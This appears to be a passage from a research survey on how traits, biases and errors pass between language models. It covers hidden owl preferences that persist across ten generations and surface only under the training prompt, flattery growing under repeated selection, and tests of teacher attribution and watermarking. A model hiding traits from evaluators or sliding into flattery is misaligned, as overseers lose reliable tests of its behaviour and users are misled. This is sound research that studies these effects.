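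### Ten generations of number sequences

Roe and colleagues' training text openly displayed the traits. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied chains in which the trait was hidden. Their paper, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extends the owl experiment to ten generations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, then had each copy continue 30,000 number sequences. A fresh copy of the base model trained on the answers that passed a numbers-only filter, then wrote number sequences to train the next copy, and so on. Only the first model in each chain trained on text about owls.

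Each generation gave three answers to each of 20 questions that asked it to choose an animal. Across three chains, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 56% in the first generation and 21% in the tenth. The unmodified base model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

They also measured how far each student had moved internally in the direction of an owl-loving teacher:

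$$\pi(M,q)=\hat v\cdot\big[h(M,q)-h(\text{base},q)\big]$$

Here $h(M,q)$ is model $M$'s internal activations just before it answers question $q$. The unit vector $\hat v$ is the average direction in which the other two chains' teachers had moved from the base model. The average leaves out the chain's own teacher so that the chain isn't judged by a direction derived from that teacher. At the tenth generation, two of the three layers tracked throughout still had about 58% of the teacher's value, and the third, an earlier layer, had 47%.

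Most of the loss came at the first step, when the training data changed from owl text to numbers. Later losses became smaller. In one of the two layers at 58%, each generation up to the fifth kept an average of 95.5% of the previous generation's value, and later generations kept an average of 98.5%. If the fitted curve continued to hold, the value would still be 45% of the teacher's after 100 generations.

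The two-belief chain instead loses the same fraction of its distance from the prior at every step. The slower pattern could arise if the trait has several components and students copy some much more faithfully than others. Alternatively, the trait may settle above zero. Ten generations were too few for Vo and colleagues to tell these possibilities apart.

### A trait that appears only with the right prompt

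All the students trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When Vo and colleagues tested the tenth generation with an empty system prompt, none of 180 answers mentioned an owl. The internal measure fell to about 30% of its value under the default prompt but was still positive for every question. The original teachers mentioned owls in 75 to 87% of their answers under the same empty prompt, so the test could detect the preference when a model expressed it.

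Nief and colleagues had already found that a hidden preference can depend on the training prompt after one generation. From the first generation on, the students in these chains almost never mentioned owls under the empty prompt, while their teachers still usually did. A developer who tested only with an empty prompt would wrongly conclude that the trait had disappeared.

Directions unrelated to owls could also give positive readings on the internal measure, so the researchers tested whether the preference remained by using each tenth-generation student's average shift as a steering vector for the untreated base model. At the strongest dose they reported, the base model mentioned owls in 21% of answers with the default prompt and 19% with the empty one. Shifts from control models produced no mentions of owls. The students had kept something that could produce the preference, even under a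 prompt where they did not express it themselves. No one has tested whether a model that never expresses a trait can pass it on to its own students.

The evidence for this slow decay is limited to one harmless trait, one base model and three chains. Vo and colleagues picked one chain in advance and the other two because unusually large shares of their teachers' answers passed the filter. They also used low-rank training, which tends to strengthen this kind of transfer.

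### Political bias in GPT-2

*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that political bias can grow without any deliberate selection of outputs. The researchers repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on political text it had written, and its continuations leaned further to the right with each generation. In their simulations, bias could increase even without sampling error, which suggests that larger samples alone would not prevent it. They also found that growing bias and model collapse were associated with different sets of neurons.

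In the first version of the study, from October 2024, keeping earlier data reduced both the bias and the collapse. According to the published version, however, bias kept growing even when such measures reduced collapse, so remedies for collapse may not protect a model's values.

The theory of iterated learning offers one possible explanation for the growth. If GPT-2 was more right-leaning than the text used to start the chain, a drift back towards its own bias would look like amplification. The growth would then stop at GPT-2's own level of bias. If the training procedure added bias at every generation, the bias could grow beyond that level.

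### When people or models choose what survives

Developers often keep only the answers that people or other models prefer, and users share some outputs more than others. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, analysed what happens when this selection repeats indefinitely. They use a formula from Ferbach and colleagues' work on curated data. A curator draws $K$ outputs and selects one, favouring those with a higher reward $r$. The share of output $x$ in the next model is then

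$$p_{t+1}(x)=K\,p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{w(x)}{w(x)+w(Y_1)+\dots+w(Y_{K-1})}\right]$$

where $w=e^{r}$ is the weight that an output's reward gives it, and $Y_1,\dots,Y_{K-1}$ are the other outputs in the draw. Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, and people compare two answers at a time. If they choose the flattering one in 60% of mixed pairs, the formula becomes

$$p_{t+1}=p_t+0.2\,p_t(1-p_t)$$

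Flattery rises to 12% after one generation, 43% after ten and 85% after twenty. The preference can become dominant without any individual choice being extreme.

Falahati and colleagues considered two curators. The model's owner decides which outputs to train on, and the public decides which released outputs to keep and share. Each has a set of favourite outputs, and the long-run result depends on how far these sets overlap:

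- If they are the same, everything outside the shared favourites disappears exponentially fast. If there is only one favourite, the model ends up producing nothing else.
- If they partly overlap, only the outputs in the overlap survive.
- If they do not overlap, the owner's favourites survive, and the public's preferences only decide which of those remain.

They also proved that whenever the two sets differ, no process of this kind can simultaneously preserve both sides' distinctive outputs, give the two curators equal influence and make the result independent of the starting distribution. Outputs within the surviving set keep the relative frequencies they had at the start, so a chance imbalance in the first model's outputs can last forever.

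These theorems assume that preferences never change, that each model fits its selected data perfectly and that synthetic data eventually swamp the original data. The owner's dominance also depends on the game's setup, in which each new model directly fits the owner's selection while the public's choices only enter a growing dataset. Real users may tire of flattery once it becomes extreme, which would stop it from taking over completely.

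Real student models also copy imperfectly. If only 90% of the flattery in the selected answers survived each round of training, selection would still make it grow, but it would level off at about 44% instead of taking over. If only 80% survived, it would fade despite users' preference for it. In this example, a rare trait grows only if selection increases it by more than copying reduces it. Predicting what will happen to a real trait would require measuring both effects.

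Selection can also preserve useful structure in a model's language. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on their own text for ten generations, restarting from the base model each time. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without selection, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of passages did not prevent the fall. The structure lasted only when another model selected the 70% that scored best on tests of whether a reader could recover their content.

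The early rise also shows why short chains can mislead. An experiment that ended after three generations would have found growth, although the score later fell below that level. To rule out the removal of noise as the cause of the rise, the researchers also started with artificially regular text. The score still rose from 0.52 to 0.54 before it fell to 0.33.

### How much data each generation passes on

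A trait can fail to pass even to the first student when there is too little training data. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in random seed, and all eight mentioned owls in every test answer. Yet the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% (444 usable examples) to 96.5%. To isolate the effect of quantity, the researchers trained students on random sets of 444 examples from a successful teacher. These students mentioned owls in 4% of answers, which was indistinguishable from the base model's rate on the same questions. A student trained on all of that teacher's usable examples mentioned owls in 37% of answers.

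Small samples also make the direction of change more random. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 typically differs from half by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a sample of 1,000. These errors can accumulate over several generations, which may help explain why Roe and colleagues saw sudden growth and sudden loss of traits with small training sets but stable traits with larger ones.

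In the theory of iterated learning, how long a trait lasts can also depend on how much data each generation receives. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) describes a simple model of language evolution in which chains quickly stop learning anything new if every generation receives the same amount of data. Increasing the amount slightly with each generation can sustain what the chain passes on, though not necessarily in the original proportions. If language models behave similarly, a developer who enlarges the synthetic training set with each generation could prolong traits that would have faded had the set stayed the same size.

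## When do shared errors prove descent?

When two manuscripts share a mistake that two scribes would be unlikely to make independently, scholars infer that one was copied from the other or that both descend from a common ancestor. It is riskier to infer from a shared mistake that one AI model learned it from another, or that both learned it from a common ancestor, because models from different companies make the same mistakes far more often than they would by random guessing.

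### How often unrelated models agree on a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
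|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some of these models are related, so Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate which factors are associated with high agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, while agreement was about 13.5 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two accurate models from different companies can therefore share more errors than two average models from the same company.

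Two of the pairs on Helm stand out. When two related Llama models from Meta were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. For Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%. Those two were both wrong on roughly 3,100 questions, about 22% of the total, and gave different wrong answers on only about four. Kim and colleagues know of no published link between them. Similar training text is unlikely to produce agreement that close, so a common origin or a mistake in the leaderboard's records seems more plausible.

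Later tests also found high agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure may overstate how much the models agree. *ADAGE* (2026), a test about proverbs, defines convergence as the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. If the Colombian figure was calculated the same way, a question that only one model misses counts as 100%, and two models guessing at random among three wrong options would average 67%.

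Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found agreement in forecasts too. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. A forecast's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Errors correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 across the three pairs of models. But both errors in a pair contain the same outcome, which makes them correlate even if the models have nothing in common. If half the events happened, two forecasters who picked probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 0.3 would have errors correlated at about 0.74. The real models did better than random, so this example doesn't show how much of their correlation is genuine, but the raw figures greatly overstate the case for a common source.

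### Why they agree

Some of the agreement comes from flaws in the tests. When an answer key is wrong, accurate models are all marked wrong for giving the right answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a science question that all four models in the study answered with D, though the official answer was B. Manrique and colleagues found that one of their hardest questions had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

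Faulty questions could partly explain why accurate models agree more. Suppose 20 of a test's 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys, so models that answer them correctly are marked wrong. Those 20 questions would make up 5% of the apparent errors of a model marked wrong on 400 questions, but 40% for a model marked wrong on 50. Models that share these apparent errors have only given the same right answers, which is no evidence that they are related.

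Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, and models write particularly tempting ones. In one part of *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), each question had one wrong option written by a human expert and two written by the model Qwen3-VL-32B. The expert's option drew 22% of the errors made by 17 models, and each of Qwen's drew about 39%. Being related to Qwen3-VL-32B made almost no difference, since the expert's option drew 21% of the errors made by Qwen-family models and 23% of those made by other models.

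Shared training text is another likely cause. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports a test of four models on ten features of 300 writing systems. The models made similar over- and underestimates of how common each feature was (correlations of 0.86 to 0.98), but agreed much less on which individual scripts they described correctly (0.37 to 0.58). The models Spiro studied had forecasting biases similar to those of human forecasters before ChatGPT. This would fit a common source in human writing, but the comparison covered only five categories of question.

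Some of the training text that models share was written by other models. If two developers' web crawls both include ChatGPT's answers, the models trained on them both descend partly from ChatGPT through its outputs, although neither developer chose this. Some of the agreement between seemingly unrelated models may therefore come from diluted shared descent.

### How much one shared error is worth

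Bayes' rule gives the weight of a shared error. Let $D$ mean that a suspect model descends from a source model, $U$ that it is unrelated, and $e$ that it makes one of the source's errors. Then

$$\frac{P(D\mid e)}{P(U\mid e)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(U)}\times\frac{P(e\mid D)}{P(e\mid U)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often descendants keep the error with how often unrelated models make it. These figures are illustrative:

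| Error | Kept by descendants | Made by unrelated models | Odds of descent if the suspect makes it | Odds if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, almost always kept | 97% | 60% | 1.6 times | divided by 13 |
| Rare, usually kept | 80% | 5% | 16 times | divided by 4.8 |
| Rare, often lost | 30% | 5% | 6 times | divided by 1.4 |

The rare error is ten times stronger evidence than the common one, even though fewer descendants keep it. Suppose an investigator considers 100 candidate sources equally likely, so the odds for any one are 1 to 99. If errors were independent, three shared rare errors would raise those odds to about 41 to 1, while it would take ten common ones to make descent as likely as not.

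The last column shows the reverse case. If an error is common and descendants almost always keep it, its presence is weak evidence of descent, but its absence is strong evidence against descent. The last row is closer to what happens when a student learns only from a teacher's outputs. Such students drop many of their teachers' mistakes, so a missing error hardly counts against descent.

Measured ratios are smaller than 16. In the illustration from *Stemma*, the ratio was 1.5 on random questions and 3.9 on questions selected for unusual errors. With four options, a model that guesses at random will match a quarter of the time, so a single match can multiply the odds by at most 4 compared with a guesser.

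Open questions allow rarer matches, but models converge there too. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree". "Oak" made up 95% of the answers, compared with 31% of people's first answers in an earlier survey. Models that avoided the most common answer mostly gave the same second choice. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were "mustard". An answer can therefore be rare overall and still be what models usually give when they avoid the most common one.

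Parikh then tested whether any two models shared more rare answers than their general tendency to give unusual answers would predict. Across 96 categories, none of the 5,460 pairs did. Related models resembled each other more than expected only when the pairs were pooled. For 56 of 93 models, the most similar other model was a relative, compared with about 43 expected from those general tendencies. The answers were preferences, not errors, but the results suggest that a few dozen ordinary questions are too few to establish that two particular models are related.

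### Why the ratios cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes that each error arises separately. For two errors, the correct calculation is

$$\frac{P(e_1,e_2\mid D)}{P(e_1,e_2\mid U)}=\frac{P(e_1\mid D)}{P(e_1\mid U)}\times\frac{P(e_2\mid e_1,D)}{P(e_2\mid e_1,U)}$$

Suppose both errors come from one unreliable web page about a treaty. Among unrelated models, 5% make the first error, and 60% of those also make the second because they learned from the same page. If 90% of descendants with the first error also have the second, the second error multiplies the odds of descent by only 1.5. Together, the two errors multiply the odds by 16 × 1.5 = 24, whereas treating them as independent would give 16 × 16 = 256.

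*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) shows how one habit can look like many separate errors. Ali gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions and looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what overall ability would explain. The strongest grouping depended on the letter of the correct answer. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the grouping followed the letter, not the question. Much of it came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Two models with that habit would share an error on most questions where "A" is wrong, so an investigator might count dozens of matches that all come from one preference.

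The way researchers run a test can have a similar effect. When Ali gave one model the same worked examples or the same random seed for every question in a run, its errors on different questions rose and fell together. Ali detected no such pattern when each answer had its own seed. So if an investigator tests two models with the same prompt, some of the models' errors may come from the prompt.

Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the options in all four positions. Only a marginal pattern remained, linked mainly to two pairs of near-duplicates: Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini, and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. Shared descent would produce this pattern, but Ali did not test why the models in each pair fail together.

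*Stemma* rotates the answer options, which protects against models' habit of favoring certain letters but not against other common causes of shared errors. For example, two of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test concerned the same government resolution, whose text the models never received. If two models gave the same wrong answers to both questions, those matches would be closer to one coincidence than to two independent ones.

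Different kinds of evidence can also overlap. Tieman and Markou compared how 38 models structured their answers to open-ended prompts. Models with more similar structure also shared more wrong answers on ten benchmarks, even after controlling for similarity in meaning and ability. The link was modest, with an average absolute correlation of 0.22. Still, an investigator who multiplies the evidence from writing style by the evidence from errors will count some of it twice.

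It is safer to score all the errors together and compare the total with totals for models known to be unrelated. But this method is circular, because it requires deciding in advance which models are unrelated. Bédier saw a similar circularity in manuscript scholarship.

### Models with several ancestors

Many models have several ancestors, because developers merge models and use more than one teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) includes a model trained on answers from both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The study measured the model's resemblance to each teacher separately, since naming only one would have been wrong.

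A tree would have to leave out one of the student model's two teachers. Biologists face the same difficulty with hybrid species. *Evolving view on phylogenetic networks* (Solís-Lemus, 2026) reviews the networks they use instead, in which a hybrid has two parents and a number $\gamma$ gives the probability that a given gene came from the first. For a student model, $\gamma$ could be the share of its inherited errors that came from one teacher.

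For example, suppose B and C each make 40 rare errors that the other does not, and a student repeats 12 of B's and 4 of C's. If an unrelated model has a 5% chance of making each error, about two matches with each of B and C would be coincidences. That leaves ten from B and two from C, which suggests B supplied five-sixths of the inherited errors. But an unrelated model would match C four or more times in about 14% of cases, so C may not have been a teacher at all. A network that includes C as a second teacher will fit at least as well as one without it, even if C was not a teacher.

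In biology, according to Solís-Lemus, errors in the data can make species appear to have mixed when they didn't, and common tests for hybrids often give false positives, especially when an ancestor is missing from the sample. Missing ancestors are a serious problem with language models too, because companies withdraw old models and keep others private. The number of possible networks of descent also grows faster than exponentially with the number of species, so most methods consider only simple ones.

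Even perfect data may not be enough to identify the right network. As with manuscripts, the root usually cannot be located from the data. Mixing between close relatives, or on top of earlier mixing, is often impossible to recover. Both kinds of mixing are likely in language models. A developer might use two versions of the same company's model as teachers and then merge the student with another model that had several teachers.

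Models may also share errors because they were trained on the same web corpus. An investigator could draw the corpus as one more ancestor, but it would have an arrow to nearly every model and could account for almost any shared error. Only errors missing from the corpus would be good evidence of another connection. Outsiders can rarely check for these because few companies publish their training data. The search is straightforward when the data is public. Parikh searched the fine-tuning data of the open model OLMo for "serendipity", the models' most common reply to "Pick a word", and found it in 395 of 2.15 million examples.

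### Resemblance from a conversation

Models can also come to resemble each other without any training. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) had one model write the first four replies in a conversation and another model continue it. A classifier that identifies models by their writing then gave higher odds that the first model had written the second model's reply. The log-odds rose by 6.5, which multiplies the odds by more than 600.

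The main cause was the style of the earlier replies. When another model restated them in its own words, the rise of 6.5 shrank by 2.7 or 4.3, depending on which model did the restating. When a third model's style replaced the first's, the continuation moved towards the third model instead. Copied phrases did not explain the effect, which was still present six replies later. The effect was much weaker in some models than in others. GPT-6.1 Sol moved by only 0.21 after a conversation begun by an open model, while several open models moved by 6.8 to 12.9 in similar tests.

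*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports similar influence when two models talk to each other. Claude Haiku's partners used more bold type and more phrases for ending a conversation, even if they rarely did so when talking to copies of themselves. The influence depended on the feature, and Qwen, for instance, made Gemini more appreciative.

An investigator should therefore question each model in a fresh conversation, because text from a longer one may carry another model's style. The effect could also mislead someone trying to identify a student's teacher. If a developer trains a student on one model's replies in conversations that a second model began, the student may pick up some of the second model's style. Tian did not test whether this happens, or whether factual errors spread through a conversation in the same way.

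### Models with recorded ancestry

Researchers could settle much of this with a benchmark of models whose full ancestry is on record, including output descent and mixtures. Existing collections record only part of that ancestry. For example, *Stemma*'s benchmark includes a Mistral model that, judging by its name, was distilled from a Qwen-based student of DeepSeek-R1, but lists it only as a relative of Mistral. If this model repeated a Qwen model's unusual mistake, the benchmark would count the match as a false alarm, although it could be a correct detection of output descent.

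Ritch used model cards and publications to assemble sets of three models with known relationships. In some, the second model descends from the first and the third from the second. In others, two of the models are more closely related to each other than to the third. Similar sets could also test output descent if they included students, their teachers and models unrelated to either.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* examines two students of DeepSeek-R1 and twelve models that other developers made from those students. By its measure, all 14 had moved towards DeepSeek-R1 from their original Qwen bases on both sets of test prompts. On one set, seven of the twelve scored higher than the student they came from, so the resemblance had not steadily faded. But the twelve started from the students' weights, which could have preserved it, so the results don't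 show whether resemblance to the teacher would survive if each generation learned only from the previous one's text.

A fuller benchmark would start many students from the same base model and give them different teachers, with some students learning from two teachers in known proportions. Other models would train on the same web text with no teacher. The students would then teach a second generation. The organisers would withhold some models from the investigators, as the organisers of the Helsinki manuscript experiment withheld some copies.

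The organisers could then measure how often students keep each error and how often models that only read the same text make it, the two rates needed for a likelihood ratio. Shared errors would be good evidence of output descent if students made a teacher's rare errors much more often than the comparison models did. If the two rates were similar, shared errors would show only that the models had read the same things. The mixtures would also show how large a second teacher's share must be before a network can detect it reliably.

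## Detecting a model's outputs in another model's training data

An investigator who suspects that one model learned from another's outputs needs a different test from a developer who wants to know whether a training corpus contains any AI-written text. A detector that recognises AI writing usually can't tell which model wrote it, and the suspected model may have learned from text that never appeared in public.

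### Watermarks that pass to the student

Shared errors and habits of style are traces that a teacher leaves by accident. A company can also plant a trace deliberately with a watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that only someone with a secret key can check. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a scheme in which the key and the last few tokens determine a "green list" at each step, containing a fixed share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary. The model slightly favours green tokens. Someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens in a text. One sample passage from a watermarked model contained 28 green tokens, where a human writer would have used about 9.

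*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that a student trained on watermarked text, which the paper calls radioactive, picks up part of the preference for green words. If the key makes "grey" green but not "overcast" after "the sky was", the teacher writes "grey" unusually often there, and so does its student. Each sequence of words has its own green list, so the student shows the preference only after sequences that occurred in its training text. Simply counting green words in the student's ordinary writing would therefore give mostly noise.

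An investigator who has the student's weights can do better by giving the student watermarked text from the teacher and recording its most likely next token at every position. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) defines the score as the share of these predictions that are green. If $N$ is the number of predictions and $G$ the number of green ones, then for a student that never met the watermark

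$$G\sim\text{Binomial}(N,\gamma)$$

The p-value is the probability that such a student would produce at least as many green predictions as the investigator counted. With $\gamma=0.25$ and 225,000 predictions, the expected number of green predictions is 56,250, with a standard deviation of about 205. A student with 57,130 green predictions, or 25.4% of the total, would have a p-value of about one in 100,000, so the test can detect a preference far too weak for a reader to notice.

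The binomial formula holds only if the predictions are independent. A model that has just read a green word may repeat it, so Sander and colleagues scored each sequence once and skipped those already in the text the model was reading. When they left out these rules in a test that used only the model's written answers, the p-values for models never trained on watermarked text were below $10^{-30}$ on average, which would have falsely identified those models as trained on it.

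For the main experiment, Llama-2-chat wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers. The researchers fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures in which the watermarked share ranged from 0 to 100%. How small a share they could detect depended on what the investigator had:

| Investigator's access to the student | Teacher's owner kept the text that the student used | Owner has only new text from the teacher |
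|---|---|---|
| Weights | $p<10^{-30}$ at a 1% share | $p<10^{-5}$ at 5% |
| Written answers only | $p<10^{-10}$ at 1% | $p<10^{-5}$ at about 10% |

The green list is determined by a number of preceding tokens, called the window, and detection is weaker when the window is longer. In a test on written answers alone, with fully watermarked training text, the average p-value was about $10^{-44}$ for a window of one token, $10^{-10}$ for two and 0.04 for four. Longer sequences recur less often, so the student has fewer chances to learn what followed them.

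### Later watermark tests

Reasoning models write long solutions, whose many word choices leave more room for a watermark. *TextSeal* (2026) describes student models trained on watermarked solutions. The strongest version of the watermark test, run with access to the weights, gave a p-value of $3.7\times10^{-110}$.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, worked on the harder case, in which the investigator sees only the student's answers. They use a small model as a probe. For any text, they calculate its gradient, which is the small change to the probe's weights that would make the probe more likely to write that text. They average the gradients of the suspect's answers, then do the same for text that the teacher wrote under its real key and under 999 decoy keys that it never used in service. Next they remove the directions that unwatermarked models have in common,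 since these mostly reflect the subject and the layout. Finally they rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's. If $b$ decoys match at least as well as the real key, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1000}$$

Chang and colleagues tested this on 1,200 students for each window length. The students were built on 24 different models and trained on a teacher's solutions to math problems. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of students when the window was one token and 45% when it was three. The 2024 test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

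These figures are for students trained entirely on watermarked solutions. With a three-token window, the new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training solutions had the watermark, and it passed 90% detection (at a 1% false-alarm rate) only when 75% had it. The threshold in the 2024 experiment was 10%, but that was 10,000 documents, whereas 10% of the 1,900 solutions Chang and colleagues' students saw was only 190. An investigator therefore can't judge from the percentage alone whether a test will work.

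Detection also depends on the subject of the test questions. Chang and colleagues tested a group of students trained on mathematics with questions in several subjects. With a one-token window and a 1% false-alarm rate, they detected every student from its answers to similar mathematics problems, but only 5% from answers about code and 1% from ordinary chat. A negative result in one subject therefore doesn't rule out that a model was trained on another model's outputs in a different subject.

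A watermark can consist of something other than word choice, and a student can acquire one without training on text that the teacher wrote. *Asking Back* (2026) describes a watermark made of habits of interaction and tests it on students from three model families. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scored the students' answers, but the students still acquired a mark that was detectable in both the form of their answers and how they solved problems. This kind of mark is relevant to DeepSeek-R1's reward model, which learned from another model's judgements of answers.

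A positive result is strong evidence that text watermarked with a particular key reached the student's training data. It doesn't show how the text got there, since a web crawl can also pick up chatbots' answers by accident.

### Naming the teacher without a watermark

Most models now in use learned from text without a watermark, so an investigator has to rely on patterns that occur naturally in the teacher's outputs. Wadhwa and colleagues found that students reproduce the sequences of parts of speech that are common in their teachers' outputs. They trained GPT-2 students on the outputs of five teachers, then built a classifier to identify each student's teacher from the 50 most common four-word patterns, such as determiner–adjective–noun–verb. The classifier was right in 51 to 71% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 20% for random guessing. A classifier based on words and short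 phrases was right in 44 to 68%, so using grammar helped, but not by much on most tasks.

A more obvious test relies on a student's writing being predictable to its teacher. It failed because the summaries written by Gemma's student were much less predictable to Gemma than expected. The whole approach works only if the true teacher is one of the five candidates, because the classifier always picks one of them.

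Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, assume that the investigator has the student's weights and can query the candidate teachers. Their method generates inputs on which the student is very confident, then picks the teacher whose outputs on those inputs best match the student's. It clearly beat earlier methods, but they tested it only on image classifiers and image generators.

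Methods for language models improved when researchers began to compare a student with its earlier version. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* applies this comparison to each sentence the student writes, when the teacher is known. If the teacher gives a sentence a much higher probability than the student did before training on the teacher's outputs, the sentence probably reflects what the student learned from the teacher.

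Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use the same comparison to find an unknown teacher. They ask each candidate teacher to answer a set of questions, then measure how surprising its answers are to the student and to an earlier model from the same family. If $\ell_S$ and $\ell_R$ are the average negative log-probabilities per token under the student and the earlier model, the candidate's score is

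$$f=\ell_R-\ell_S$$

Suppose candidate A's answers score 1.2 under the earlier model and 0.9 under the student, while candidate B's score 0.70 and 0.65, where a lower score means the answers are more predictable. A is more likely to be the teacher, because its score fell by 0.3 and B's fell by only 0.05. B's answers are still more predictable under the student, but that may be because B writes simply.

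Rawat and colleagues trained 19 small students on the outputs of three teachers, and the method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. Without the earlier model as a reference, likelihood identified the right teacher for 29% of Llama's students and none of the others. Just 32 training examples were enough to rank the right teacher first. In the main test, the method also identified DeepSeek-R1 among ten candidates for all seven of its publicly known students.

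Those results depended on the teacher's written reasoning. When given only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method never identified it as the teacher. This seriously limits the method, because several companies that complain of copying show users only a summary of their models' reasoning.

### How often the tests accuse the wrong model

Picking the likeliest of several teachers is easier than deciding whether any of them was the teacher. For that decision, Rawat and colleagues require the top candidate to beat the runner-up by a margin, which they set using students whose teachers they know. They then removed the true teacher from the list and counted how often the method still accused someone:

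| Students tested | True teacher detected | Wrong teacher accused when the true one was absent |
|---|---|---|
| New students of familiar teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Students of a teacher not used to set the margin | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Public students of DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The method found all the students of the two reasoning models but only one of Llama's seven. Zero errors in 19 is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. Every student in these tests had a teacher of some kind, so the table doesn't show how often the method would flag a model that had none, which is the error rate that matters most to a company facing an accusation.

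Training on the same data could cause such errors. Wu and colleagues, who made TokenPrint, found that models trained separately on the same data were as alike as a fine-tuned model and its base. Comparing a model with its earlier version controls for resemblance the earlier version already had, but not for resemblance that comes from newer data. If a developer updates its web crawl between two versions, and the new pages contain another company's chatbot answers, the later version will resemble that chatbot more.

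Rawat and colleagues applied their method to three models whose history is in question, and they describe the findings as preliminary. The clearest case is Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which had moved furthest towards DeepSeek-R1 compared with a preview version from November 2024. DeepSeek-R1 came out between the two versions. The method ranked OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview near the top of the possible teachers for DeepSeek-R1, and it ranked DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview highest for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. Taken at face value, these results would mean that OpenAI and DeepSeek each trained a model on the other's outputs.

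Poorly matched reference models are one reason for doubt. GPT-OSS has no close predecessor with public weights, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, from 2019. The score therefore reflects everything that changed in language models over the six years between the two models.

They also looked for o1's habit of using unusual typographic characters more than other models do. They measured how much worse a model scored on o1's text when plain codes replaced those characters. The gap was 0.06 to 0.07 in students that had trained on o1's outputs, at most 0.04 in models that probably had not, and 0.94 in DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's gap is hard to interpret as a stronger version of the same effect because it is more than ten times as large as the gap in known students. It may partly reflect the reference model, an older and much smaller DeepSeek model. One of the paper's six authors works at OpenAI,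 which also helped fund the research, though the results for GPT-OSS were unflattering to the company.

### Finding model-written text in a corpus

A developer screening a corpus doesn't need to know who wrote each page, only how much of it came from models and which parts to remove. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a score for this purpose that requires no access to the models that wrote the text. It combines three features, each linked to a symptom of model collapse or to how models write:

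- Lexical diversity, the number of different words relative to the length of the text, which tends to fall.
- The tail of rare word sequences, which gets thinner.
- Disagreement among three small language models about how predictable the text is. They tend to agree more about generated text than about human text.

Human writing varies on all three, so the method first measures them in a sample from before generative AI. If $f$ is the corpus's list of three values, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of those values in the human sample, the score is

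$$s=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

With a single feature, the score is the number of standard deviations from the human average. If human texts average 0.60 for lexical diversity with a standard deviation of 0.02, a corpus at 0.54 scores 3. With several features, $\Sigma$ prevents the score from counting the same deviation twice when two features usually move together.

The tests were very small. In the first, Myakala and colleagues mixed eight ordinary sentences with six repetitive templates to make 36 tiny corpora. The combined score ranked the corpora well by their share of artificial text (a rank correlation of 0.93), but lexical diversity alone did better (0.97). The combined score might be more useful for fluent generated text, where the loss of vocabulary is less obvious. In another test, which used text from four small language models, the probability that a generated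 document scored higher than a human one ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, with each figure based on 12 generated and 12 human documents.

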